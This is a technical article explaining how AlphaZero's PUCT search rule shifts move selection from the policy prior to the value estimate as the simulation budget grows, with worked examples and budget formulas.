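# How the PUCT selection rule shifts control from the policy prior to the value estimate as search grows

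## How AlphaZero-style search uses a policy and a value estimate

AlphaZero is a program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017. It chooses moves by tree search, which means it examines possible continuations from the current position and then plays the best move it found. A neural network guides the search with two outputs, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. PUCT, short for "Predictive Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees", is the rule that combines these outputs to choose which move the search examines next. DeepMind's earlier Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, its later program MuZero and the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) all use versions of it.

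Each move therefore depends on both the policy's probabilities and the value estimates, and the move alone does not show which of them decided it. The probabilities may have favoured it from the start, or the value estimates may have overturned a different first choice. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it picks moves from the probabilities alone, without search. At that gap, the weaker side can expect to score less than one point in a hundred games.

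The amount of search per move also varies widely. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 800 simulations per move in training. In the match against the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move and searched roughly 80,000 positions a second. That is about 4.8 million positions per move, some 6,000 times the amount used in training.

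### The game tree and its statistics

A game tree has a position at every node and a legal move on every branch. The root is the position from which the program must move. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250, so no program can build the whole tree. AlphaZero adds one position at a time, using its learned policy and value estimate to choose where.

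The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. This probability is called the policy prior, P, because the network produces it before any search below the move. The value network takes a position and estimates the result for the player to move as a single number, v, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero merged them (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), and in its successors "policy network" and "value network" refer to two outputs of one network.

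For each move in the tree the search stores three numbers:

- P, the policy prior, which stays fixed for the whole search.
- n, the visit count, the number of simulations that have passed through the move.
- Q, the backed-up value, the average of all evaluations made below the move.

Each position also has a total count, N, of the simulations run from it. At the root, N is the search budget used so far.

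All of these can be examined separately. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) shows them on separate boards for a position from an informal game between AlphaGo and the European champion Fan Hui. One board shows the value network's estimate for the position after each move, others show the backed-up values, another shows the policy's probabilities, and another shows the percentage of simulations each move received. Working out what decided a move requires at least these four kinds of information.

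### One simulation

A simulation is one pass down the tree to a new position, followed by an update of the statistics along the path. It has four phases.

The first step is selection. Starting at the root, the search uses the PUCT rule to choose a move, goes to the resulting position, and repeats this until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. When it is the opponent's turn, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view.

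The next step, expansion, adds the new position to the tree and creates an entry for each legal move. Each entry starts with n = 0, Q = 0 and the prior that the policy network just computed for that move.

In the evaluation phase, the value network supplies v for the same position. AlphaZero gets both the policy and v from one network call. If the game is already over at that position, the program uses the actual result instead of v. The original AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast game played to the end by a much simpler policy. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts.

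The last phase is backup. The search goes back up the path and updates each move it passed through:

Q ← (n·Q + v) / (n + 1), then n ← n + 1

The sign of v flips at every level because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. Suppose a move has four visits and an average value of +0.20, and the fifth simulation returns −0.30. The new average is (0.80 − 0.30)/5 = +0.10.

Backup never changes a prior. Q averages only value estimates and the results of finished games, although priors deeper in the tree influence which positions enter the average.

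AlphaZero averages the evaluations in a subtree, whereas conventional chess engines compute a minimax value, which assumes the best reply at every step and so passes a single evaluation up to the root. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax also passes up a neural network's largest errors, while errors tend to cancel in an average over a large subtree. However, an average reacts slowly when the search finds a refutation. If ten simulations below a move return +0.3 and the eleventh finds a refutation worth −0.9, the average is still +0.19, and it falls further only as more simulations follow the refutation.

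### The PUCT rule

At each position on the way down, the search takes the move with the largest score:

score = Q + U, where U = c · P · √N / (1 + n)

The second term, U, is the exploration bonus. The rule adapts PUCB, a formula for bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Q raises the score of moves that have led to well-evaluated positions. P makes the bonus proportional to the policy's probability, so a move with a prior of 0.6 starts with six times the bonus of a move at 0.1. Dividing by 1 + n shrinks the bonus as the move collects visits, to half after one visit and a tenth after nine. √N raises the bonus of every move as the total number of visits grows. An unvisited move has a bonus of c·P·√N, which grows without limit while Q can never exceed 1, so any move with a prior above zero is eventually visited. If a move keeps a steady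 share of the simulations, its bonus falls roughly as 1/√N.

The exploration constant, c, sets the exchange rate between bonus and value. AlphaGo used c = 5. In later programs c is a constant only in name. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, gives the form

c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,652 + 1) / 19,652)

and describes the two fixed numbers as controlling the influence of the prior relative to the value. For board games MuZero took them over from AlphaZero. The logarithm hardly matters in a short search: at 800 simulations c is 1.29. At 4.8 million it would be about 6.75, so a very long search gives the prior more weight than a fixed c would.

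A calculation that copies these constants can go wrong if it puts Q on a different scale. The MuZero paper uses values between 0 and 1. This halves every difference in Q between moves compared with a scale from −1 to +1, so the same c gives the prior twice as much weight relative to Q. Outside board games, rewards have no natural range, so MuZero rescales Q by the smallest and largest values in the tree so far. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) also describes such a normalization, to make the search settings independent of the size of the rewards.

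The search also needs a starting value to use as Q before a move's first visit. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* gives this value as 0 for AlphaZero, which means a draw on the scale from −1 to +1 but would mean a certain loss on a scale from 0 to 1. Lc0 starts from the parent position's Q and subtracts an amount that depends on the priors of the moves already visited.

### The first simulations by hand

In this example, the root has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every evaluation below A returns +0.1, and every evaluation below B returns +0.4. Real evaluations vary from visit to visit, but constant ones make the arithmetic easier to follow. The constant c is 1.25 and the starting value is 0. The first simulation evaluates the root and counts as one visit to it, so N = 1 when the second simulation makes the first choice.

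| Simulation | N | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 0.750 = 0.750 | 0 + 0.375 = 0.375 | 0 + 0.125 = 0.125 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 + 0.530 = 0.630 | 0 + 0.530 = 0.530 | 0 + 0.177 = 0.177 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1 + 0.433 = 0.533 | 0 + 0.650 = 0.650 | 0 + 0.217 = 0.217 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 + 0.500 = 0.600 | 0.4 + 0.375 = 0.775 | 0 + 0.250 = 0.250 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
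| 6 | 5 | 0.1 + 0.559 = 0.659 | 0.4 + 0.280 = 0.680 | 0 + 0.280 = 0.280 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.1 + 0.612 = 0.712 | 0.4 + 0.230 = 0.630 | 0 + 0.306 = 0.306 | A | 3, 3, 0 |

Simulation 2 uses the prior alone because every Q is still zero. At simulation 3, A and B have equal bonuses because A has twice B's prior, but its one visit has doubled its divisor. A's small positive value breaks the tie in A's favor. B gets its first visit at simulation 4 because of its bonus, before the search has any evidence that B is good.

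The value estimate first overrides the exploration bonus at simulation 5. A has the larger bonus, 0.500 against 0.375, but the search selects B because its value estimate is 0.3 higher. The same happens at simulation 6, by a much smaller margin. By simulation 7, three consecutive visits to B have reduced its bonus enough that A's larger bonus outweighs B's higher value, and the search selects A.

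C has still not been visited. If we continue the calculation, its score first exceeds those of A and B at simulation 20, when A has seven visits and B has eleven. Until then, the value network does not evaluate any position below C, however good C may be.

How root visits are counted matters in these opening steps. Zahavy and colleagues define N as the visit count of the parent position, and the table uses this convention. The MuZero formula instead sums the visits to the moves, so at the first choice N = 0, every move scores zero, and the prior has no effect. After a few simulations, the difference of one between the two counts is negligible.

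Visit counts from a fast engine can also differ a little from the table, which assumes one simulation at a time. Fast engines evaluate many positions at once, so they must select new paths before earlier results have come back. AlphaGo temporarily recorded each pending simulation as several losses, which steered parallel searches away from the same path. Lc0 raises n for the pending visit and leaves Q unchanged.

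### From visit counts to a move

When the simulation budget runs out, the program chooses a move using only the visit counts at the root. In match play, AlphaZero takes the move with the most visits. In the example, the same priors and values lead it to play A after four simulations and B after six. The two moves are tied after five or seven simulations, and the version that Zahavy and colleagues describe breaks ties at random.

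In training the program needs variety, so it draws a move at random in proportion to the visits. A temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leader:

probability of a move = n^(1/T) / (sum of n^(1/T) over all moves)

With three visits to B and two to A, a temperature T of 1 gives B a 60% chance of being played. The chance rises to 69% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.25, and as T approaches zero, the draw becomes the match rule of playing the most-visited move. MuZero used these three temperatures in turn while training on Atari games. Zahavy and colleagues use a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game and play the most-visited move after that. AlphaZero's training games also add random noise to the priors at the root, so a prior P logged during self-play may differ from the policy network's own output. The policy network is also trained to match the visit distribution.

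In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues choose moves by visit count rather than by Q, the search's estimate of how good each move is, because the visit count is less sensitive to outliers. Suppose the first evaluation of C, at simulation 20, is mistakenly +0.9. C now has the highest Q of the three moves after a single network call, so a program that chose by Q would play it, while one that chose by visits would still play B, which has eleven visits to C's one. If the next evaluations of C are poor, its average drops and the error does no harm.

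That protection delays the switch to a better move when the surprising evaluation is correct. If C is worth +0.9 and every later evaluation confirms it, the search gives C every simulation from the twentieth on, but C overtakes B in visits only at the thirty-first. A search that stopped at simulation 25 would play B even though C had the higher Q. AlphaGo addressed this by searching longer when the most-visited move was not the one with the highest Q.

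The program plays the most-visited move, so whether the policy or the value estimate determined its choice depends on how the search divided its simulations among the moves. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues write that the selection rule at first favors moves with a high prior and few visits, but that as simulations accumulate it comes to favor the moves with the highest Q. AlphaZero took its search from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, and the description also fits AlphaZero's rule.

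They do not say how many simulations this change takes. In the example, the value gap first outweighed a larger bonus at the fifth simulation, and the search first examined C, which had a prior of 0.1, at the twentieth. A smaller value gap or a more lopsided prior would move both points, possibly by thousands of simulations. Both points can be calculated from P, Q, c and N.

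## Calculating how visits divide between prior and value at a given budget

The search always visits the move with the highest score. Each visit shrinks that move's exploration bonus and raises the bonuses of the others, so over many simulations the scores of all the moves even out. This is enough to calculate the visit distribution without running the search.

The calculation assumes that each move's backed-up value Q stays fixed and that the search has already visited every move. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real search, because Q changes as the tree deepens and a move with a low prior can go unvisited for a long time.

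### The equal-score formula

Suppose the scores have all reached a common level, α. Then every move satisfies

Q + c · P · √N / n = α

The PUCT rule divides by 1 + n, but the 1 hardly matters once a move has more than a few visits. Solving for n and dividing by N gives the move's share of the visits:

n / N = λ · P / (α − Q), where λ = c / √N

The only unknown is α, and we can find it because the shares must sum to 1. It must be above the highest Q, since otherwise some share would be negative. As α rises from there, the sum of the shares falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value works. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, find it with Newton's method, which solves an equation by successive approximation. Trial and error also works, and α always lies between the largest Q + λP of any move and the largest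 Q plus λ.

The three-move example from the previous section shows the procedure. A, B and C have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A and B have values of 0.1 and 0.4. We assume here that C has a value of 0. With c = 1.25 and 800 simulations, λ is 0.0442. At α = 0.42 the shares sum to 0.76, so α is too high. At α = 0.41 they sum to 1.42, so α is too low. At α = 0.41465 they sum to 1, and A gets about 67 visits, B 724 and C 9. The program plays B, although the policy prior gave A twice B's probability.

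Control shifts because λ shrinks as N grows. In a short search, λ is large, so α lies far above every Q. The distances α − Q are then nearly the same for all moves, and the shares are close to the priors. As λ shrinks, α falls towards the highest Q. The best move's distance approaches zero, and because the formula divides by this distance, that move gets nearly all the visits.

### What the search maximizes

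*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* proves that the same shares solve an optimization problem. Of all the ways to divide the visits, they maximize

(sum of y · Q) − λ · KL(P, y)

Here y is a move's share of the visits. The first term is the expected value of a move drawn at random according to those shares. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

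KL(P, y) = sum of P · ln(P / y)

The penalty is zero when the visit distribution matches the prior and grows as the two diverge. Its weight, λ, halves each time the search budget quadruples.

Frankston and Howard give a short derivation. If a move's share y increases slightly, the objective changes at the rate Q + λP/y. Replacing y with n/N and λ with c/√N turns this into Q + cP√N/n, which is the PUCT score without the 1 in its denominator. At the maximum, these rates must be equal for all moves, because otherwise shifting a little of the share from a move with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the objective. The objective is therefore at its maximum exactly when the scores are equal. By always choosing the move with the highest score, the search puts each simulation where it raises the objective fastest.

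Visit counts are whole numbers, so a search can only approximate the ideal shares. To handle small counts exactly, the 2020 proof adds one imaginary visit to each move, which changes λ to c√N/(M + N) for a position with M moves. It then shows that the search always selects a move whose share is at or below its target. If the targets stayed fixed during the search, no share would differ from its target by more than (M − 1)/(M + N). This bound is one percentage point for two moves and 100 simulations. For 35 moves, a typical number in chess, it is 4 points at 800 simulations but 25 points at 100, so the formula is unreliable for very short searches with many legal moves.

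The targets move as N grows because λ falls. If the values are fixed, the target number of visits for each move only increases, so the search never needs to undo visits. This is no longer guaranteed if Q drifts. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that backed-up values do drift, because later simulations follow a different selection policy as the tree changes.

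*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* replaced the visit distribution with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. At 50 simulations per move, using the exact solution to choose actions or to train the policy network made no noticeable difference to the scores. At 5 simulations, the exact solution scored better, mainly because of its use in training. This is what we would expect if visit counts approximate the solution well at 50 simulations and badly at 5, but the evidence is indirect because game scores do not measure the visit shares themselves.

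### The opposite penalty gives a different answer

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and many other methods in reinforcement learning use it the other way round, as KL(y, P) = sum of y · ln(y/P). Setting the rates of change equal then gives

y proportional to P · exp(Q / λ)

This formula is easier to use because it has no α to solve for, but it describes a different search. The penalty in the PUCT objective grows without limit as the share of any move with a nonzero prior approaches zero, so the search keeps giving such a move a substantial number of visits. The opposite penalty stays finite, and a worse move's share can become exponentially small.

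In a two-move example with an exploration constant of 1.25, move A has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0, while move B has a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.2. The worse move therefore has a much higher prior.

| Simulations, N | λ | B's share under PUCT | B's share under P · exp(Q/λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.395 | 17% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.125 | 50% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 83% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 94% | over 99.99% |

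In the row for 100 simulations, α is 0.225, so A's share is 0.125 × 0.9 / 0.225 and B's is 0.125 × 0.1 / 0.025, both of which equal one half. At 10 simulations, B's share of 17% would be 1.7 visits, but visits are whole numbers. Applying the PUCT rule by hand, with both values known from the start, gives A eight of the first ten visits and B two.

In a PUCT program, the two moves are level at 100 simulations, but the exponential formula would predict that the prior still decides the move by a wide margin. At 10,000 simulations, A still has about 560 visits, but the formula would predict almost none.

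Some newer programs use the exponential form. Oren and colleagues adopt it for their own search method and describe its use in the earlier GumbelMCTS. They say few programs use the exact PUCT solution, which requires solving for α numerically. GumbelMCTS replaces 1/λ with a multiplier on Q that rises in proportion to the largest visit count, whereas 1/λ rises only with √N. The value estimate therefore outweighs the prior sooner in a long search, and budgets calculated for PUCT do not apply to such programs.

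### The budget at which the better move takes half the visits

The program plays the most-visited move, so with two moves the important budget is the one at which the better move reaches half the visits. Let p be the better move's prior, which is below one half, and let the gap be the difference in Q. Setting both shares to one half in the equal-score formula gives

α − (Q of the worse move) = 2λ(1 − p)

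α − (Q of the better move) = 2λp

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves gap = 2λ(1 − 2p). Replacing λ with c/√N and solving for N gives

N = (2c(1 − 2p) / gap)²

Below this budget the program plays the move that the prior favours, and above it the move with the higher backed-up value. For c = 1.25 the budgets are:

| Value gap | Better move's prior 0.4 | Prior 0.1 | Prior close to 0 |
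|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 100 | 156 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 62,500 |

The gap affects the budget far more than the prior does. Halving the gap quadruples the budget, whereas cutting the prior from 0.1 to 0.001 at a gap of 0.2 raises it only from 100 to 156. The budget cannot exceed (2c/gap)², however small the better move's prior, because the factor 1 − 2p cannot exceed 1. This limit applies only after the search has visited the move, and with a prior of 0.001 the first visit can take much longer than 156 simulations.

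The exponential formula has no such ceiling. Its half-share budget is (c · ln((1 − p)/p) / gap)². At a gap of 0.2, this is about 190 simulations for a prior of 0.1 and 1,860 for a prior of 0.001.

The prior therefore controls the division of visits longest where the backed-up values differ least. If the values are right, a program that follows the prior there loses little. With a gap of 0.01 on the scale from −1 to +1, choosing the worse move gives up one two-hundredth of the difference between a win and a loss. But if the gap is small because of an error in the value network, the program may be relying on the prior to choose between a winning move and a losing one.

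With more than two moves, B can overtake A before either has half the visits. If both have share s at that moment, then

gap = λ · (P of A − P of B) / s

Suppose A has a prior of 0.5 and a value of 0, and B has 0.1 and 0.2 as before. Several poor moves share the remaining prior of 0.4, each with a value of −0.5. B matches A's visit count at about 32 simulations, when each has 44% of the visits. The budget is lower than 100 because A's prior exceeds B's by 0.4 instead of 0.8. The budget depends on the difference between the two leading candidates, so a half-share calculation that treats all of B's rivals as one move can overstate it.

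### What remains of the prior after the better move has won

Once the better move has nearly all the visits, its bonus is close to zero and α is close to its Q. The worse move's bonus must then make up the whole gap, which gives

visits to the worse move ≈ c · P · √N / gap

In the two-move example, A gets about 560 visits in 10,000 simulations and 5,600 in a million, so its visit count grows while its share falls from 5.6% to 0.56%. B reaches 90% of the visits at about 3,100 simulations but doesn't reach 99% until about 316,000. Because the prior is a multiplier in the formula, doubling a worse move's prior doubles the simulations spent on it at any large budget, long after the prior has stopped determining which move the program plays.

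Frankston and Howard illustrate the effect with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, so their average payouts are +0.2 and −0.2. The prior is the same for both. Over 200 simulations the two PUCT scores converge, as the derivation implies, but the search never stops pulling the worse machine. That machine's share of the pulls falls in proportion to 1/√N. With c = 1.25, the equal-score formula gives it about 20 of the 200 pulls.

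In another of their examples, two moves have values of 1 and 1.98 and equal priors, with c = 1 and 1,002 simulations to divide between them. The exact solution and the approximation both give the worse move a 1.6% share.

These extra visits may still be useful when the program searches with a learned model of the game instead of the actual rules, as MuZero does. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Atari Breakout. They found that the model's value predictions became less accurate for policies further from the one that had produced its training data. The prior steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate, so a prior that keeps its influence for longer also helps protect the search from values that look high only because the model is wrong.

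### Why PUCT keeps more of the prior than UCT

The persistence of the prior comes from the √N in the bonus, which older search rules do not have. UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", uses the bonus

c · √(ln N / (1 + n))

UCT has no prior, and its bonus for a neglected move grows only with √(ln N). A clearly worse move therefore gets about c² · ln N / gap² visits, by the same equal-score argument. With c = 1.25, a gap of 0.2 and even priors, the two rules behave similarly up to 10,000 simulations, where the worse move has about 300 visits under PUCT and 250 under UCT. At a million simulations, it has about 3,100 under PUCT and 500 under UCT.

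Nobody appears to have published a reason for the change. In *PUCT formula*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, Sheppard (2018) observed that AlphaGo Zero's rule does not look like a variant of UCT, because it has no logarithm and divides by 1 + n outside the square root. According to course slides from Charles University in Prague, ÚFAL's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), no AlphaZero paper discusses the modification. PUCB, the bandit formula that the AlphaGo papers cite, also uses the prior differently. Hoagy (2022) explains in *Understanding MuZero* that PUCB subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/P, which grows without limit as the prior approaches zero. PUCT instead multiplies the bonus by P.

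The optimization result justifies a rule after the fact. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) turns it into a method for designing new rules. Weichart starts from a bonus with no prior and finds the penalty whose rate of change produces it. He then rewrites the penalty to measure distance from the prior and derives the new bonus from it. Applying this method to UCT gives UCT-P, which the 2020 analysis had already proposed. Applying it to a bandit rule that accounts for how much each move's results vary gives two new rules, UCT-V-P and PUCT-V. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the results below a move, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The last column follows from the equal-score argument.

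| Rule | Exploration bonus | Visits to a clearly worse move |
|---|---|---|
| UCT | c · √(ln N / (1 + n)) | c² · ln N / gap² |
| UCT-P | c · √(P · ln N / (1 + n)) | c² · P · ln N / gap² |
| PUCT | c · P · √N / (1 + n) | c · P · √N / gap |
| UCT-V-P | c₁ · σ · √(P · ln N / (1 + n)) + c₂ · P · ln N / (1 + n) | proportional to P · ln N |
| PUCT-V | c₁ · σ · P · √N / (1 + n) + c₂ · P · ln N / (1 + n) | (c₁ · σ · P · √N + c₂ · P · ln N) / gap |

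Every rule that includes a prior gives a worse move visits in proportion to that move's prior. The rules differ in how fast these visits accumulate, and the visits grow with √N only under PUCT and PUCT-V.

Weichart compared the rules on a bandit with two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The reward probabilities were 0.8 and 0.9 in one test, 0.895 and 0.900 in another, and 0.890 and 0.895 in a third. Weichart ran each rule for 400,000 pulls. The better arm had an uninformative prior of 0.5 in one set of runs and a prior of 0.8 in the other. Weichart measured cumulative regret, the total reward lost by pulling the worse arm.

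Regret is the gap multiplied by the number of pulls of the worse arm. Under PUCT, when the approximation holds, the gap cancels out and regret is about c · P · √N, where P is the worse arm's prior. Raising the better arm's prior from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the worse arm's from 0.5 to 0.2, which should cut regret by about 60%. The approximation is rough at a gap of 0.005, but the full formula with c = 1.25 gives nearly the same reduction, with the worse arm's share of the 400,000 pulls falling from 16% to 6%.

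Weichart found that the informative prior substantially reduced regret for all the rules that use one. A bandit is a fair setting for the formula because each arm's true value is fixed and no tree grows beneath it. So a prior can still have a large effect on total regret after hundreds of thousands of pulls, even when pull counts alone eventually identify the better arm.

PUCT-V had lower regret than PUCT in all three tests and with both priors, most clearly at the small gaps. It multiplies the main part of the bonus by the arm's standard deviation, which is about 0.3 for an arm that gives a reward with a probability of about 0.9, so that part shrinks by about 70%. In a game tree, the same factor would shift control to the value estimate sooner wherever the evaluations below a move agree. Applying the half-share formula to a program that uses PUCT-V requires replacing c with a quantity that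 differs from move to move.

### Settings to read off before calculating

These formulas depend on c and the gap only through their ratio, so rescaling Q without rescaling c changes the budget. If a program stores values from 0 to 1, the gap of 0.2 in the two-move example becomes 0.1, and with c still at 1.25 the half-share budget rises from 100 simulations to 400.

If a program rescales Q during the search, the calculation must use the rescaled gap, which can change as the search proceeds. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* rescales Q by the range of values in the tree, so a gap of 0.05 becomes 0.25 if those values run from 0.4 to 0.6. A better move with a small prior then needs about 100 simulations to reach half the visits. If the search then finds a position worth 0, the range triples, the gap shrinks to 0.083, and the move needs about 900 simulations.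 One bad position anywhere in the tree can therefore give the prior more weight at the root, even though the priors and values of the root moves haven't changed.

The exploration constant c also changes with the budget, because in AlphaZero and MuZero it includes a logarithm that grows with N. ÚFAL notes that the AlphaZero paper gives the two fixed numbers in the formula, 1.25 and 19,652, without any supporting experiments. Hoagy calculates that the logarithm adds at most 0.017 at 800 simulations and concludes that it can seemingly be ignored. That figure uses base-10 logarithms. The natural logarithm gives 0.040, which is still only 3% of 1.25, so the conclusion holds for searches of the length used in training, but it fails for long ones. At a million simulations the logarithm is 3.95 and c is about 5.2. The penalty weight λ is then 0.0052, which a search with c fixed at 1.25 would reach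 at about 58,000 simulations. In terms of the balance between prior and value, most of the additional simulations only offset the growth of c.

Because c now depends on N, finding the half-share budget takes a few rounds of substitution: calculate N, update c, and repeat until N settles. For a better move with a prior close to 0, the results are:

| Value gap | Budget with c fixed at 1.25 | Budget with growing c |
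|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 156 | 158 |
| 0.05 | 2,500 | 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 62,500 | 1.1 million |

It is often more useful to turn the formula round and ask how large a gap must be to overturn the prior at a given budget:

gap = 2c(1 − 2p) / √N

For a better move with a very small prior, the threshold is about 0.09 at AlphaZero's training budget of 800 simulations. It is about 0.006 in the searches from its match against Stockfish, which were about 6,000 times as long. The threshold therefore fell by a factor of only 15, whereas with a fixed c it would have fallen by a factor of 77.

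Lc0's constant grows even faster. Lc0's *Engine parameters* lists defaults of 1.75 for the initial value, 38,739 for the base and 3.89 for a factor that multiplies the logarithm. These give a c of about 1.8 at 800 simulations and 14.5 at a million. At a million simulations, the prior has the same weight as it would at about 14,500 simulations with c fixed at 1.75. With Lc0's defaults, a gap of 0.01 and a very small prior, the half-share budget is about 31 million simulations.

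The defaults also change between versions. *Understanding CPuct settings in Lc0 v0.19.1* (Jupiter, 2018), a forum post that plots the constant against search size, lists defaults of 3.0, 19,652 and 2.0, which give a constant of about 10.9 at a million simulations. A calculation for a particular game therefore needs the settings of the version that played it.

Lc0 also flattens the prior before the search uses it. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the policy temperature (1.36 by default), and rescales the results to sum to 1. Priors of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.83 and 0.17. In the two-move example, with c still at 1.25, this change alone lowers the half-share budget from 100 simulations to 70.

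## Calculating when a low-prior move is first searched

The half-share formula applies only to moves that the search has visited. Before its first visit, a move has no evaluations, so its score is the starting value plus the exploration bonus. If the policy network gives a move a prior of 0.001, the move can go unvisited for hundreds of thousands of simulations, even if it wins the game.

### The first-visit threshold

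The exploration bonus of an unvisited move is c · P · √N, so the search first tries the move when

starting value + c · P · √N > score of the leading move

Once the leading move has most of the visits, its own bonus is small and we can ignore it. Let D be the difference between the leader's Q and the starting value. Solving for N gives

N ≈ (D / (c · P))²

For example, D is 1 when the leader is completely winning and the starting value is 0. The table gives the thresholds for c = 1.25 and for the growing c that AlphaZero and MuZero use.

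| Policy prior | D = 1, fixed c | D = 1, growing c | D = 0.3, fixed c | D = 0.3, growing c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,400 | 4,700 | 576 | 550 |
| 0.001 | 640,000 | 105,000 | 57,600 | 22,000 |
| 0.0001 | 64 million | 2.6 million | 5.76 million | 460,000 |

When c is fixed, a prior ten times smaller raises the threshold for the first visit a hundredfold. The half-share budget, by contrast, has a ceiling however small the prior is. Growth in c delays the point at which a better move takes over the visits, but it makes the first visit happen sooner, because a larger c raises the bonus of every unvisited move.

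The formula is least accurate in short searches, where the leader's bonus is still significant. In the three-move example, C has a prior of 0.1 and the leader B has a value of 0.4, so the formula gives N = 10. The search first visited C at N = 19, because B's bonus had raised B's score to about 0.54. Using 0.54 instead of 0.4 in the formula gives the correct N. For a prior of 0.01 and a D of 0.3, the leader's bonus raises the threshold from 576 to about 760, but for a prior of 0.001 it raises the threshold by only a few percent. If D is zero, the bonuses alone determine the choice, and the first visit comes after about 1/P simulations.

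We can also turn the formula round to find the smallest prior that gets a visit within a given budget:

P ≈ D / (c · √N)

At AlphaZero's training budget of 800 simulations, a move needs a prior of nearly 3% to be searched if D is 1, and nearly 1% if D is 0.3. In the searches from its match against Stockfish, a prior of 0.007% was enough even when D was 1.

### Moves that the search never visits

With enough simulations, PUCT visits every move with a positive prior, so the common claim that it never searches low-prior moves is true only for a particular budget. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* that MuZero visits only the high-prior moves when the number of simulations is limited. In *Generation and Evaluation of Exploration Terms for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave stores only the 32 highest-prior moves of each Go position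 because PUCT "essentially never" selects the others, particularly at small budgets. His searches ran for at most 2,048 simulations.

If a move's prior is exactly zero, its exploration term stays zero however large N grows. Policy networks normally give every legal move some probability, so a zero comes from rounding or is set by the program. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020) set the prior to zero for moves that their engine, CrazyAra, has proved to be losing. This is safe if the proof is correct.

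Pruning can also exclude a move before the search has visited it. By default, Lc0 stops simulating moves that can no longer become the most visited in the time left. An unvisited move cannot catch the leader once the leader has more visits than there are simulations remaining. For a dominant leader, this happens about halfway through the search, and Lc0's default pruning setting of 1.33 excludes moves even earlier. A low-prior move must therefore reach its first-visit threshold within roughly the first half of the search, or it gets no visits.

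### How the starting value changes the threshold

Programs that use the PUCT rule differ in the starting value they give unvisited moves, and this choice can change the threshold more than a hundredfold. AlphaGo Zero starts unvisited moves at 0, an even position on its scale from −1 to +1. AlphaZero's pseudocode also returns 0 for an unvisited move, but the sources conflict on what that 0 means.

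Lc0's primer treats an unvisited move's initial value of 0 as a draw, in line with the AlphaZero paper's scoring of results. However, Matthew Lai of DeepMind, posting as matthewlai (2018) in *Alphazero news*, wrote that all of AlphaZero's values were between 0 and 1, which would make 0 a loss. Leela Chess Zero's project update *Leela in December* (2019) also reported that AlphaZero assumes unvisited moves are losing. The evidence favors reading 0 as a loss, because Lai worked on AlphaZero and AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, also uses values from 0 to 1.

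The starting value of unvisited moves has a large effect on when a low-prior move is first searched. Suppose the leader is valued exactly as a draw, another move has a prior of 0.001, and c is 1.25. If unvisited moves start as draws, the other move gets its first visit after about 1,000 simulations. If they start as losses on a scale from 0 to 1, D is 0.5 and the first visit comes after about 160,000. CrazyAra starts unvisited moves at −1 on a scale from −1 to +1 and uses an initial c of 2.5. These settings double both the value differences and the bonuses, so they lead to the same choices as a start of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 with c = 1.25.

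Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, uses a reduced parent value, as Lc0 does. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, gives this version:

starting value = parent's value − 0.2 · √(total prior of the moves already visited)

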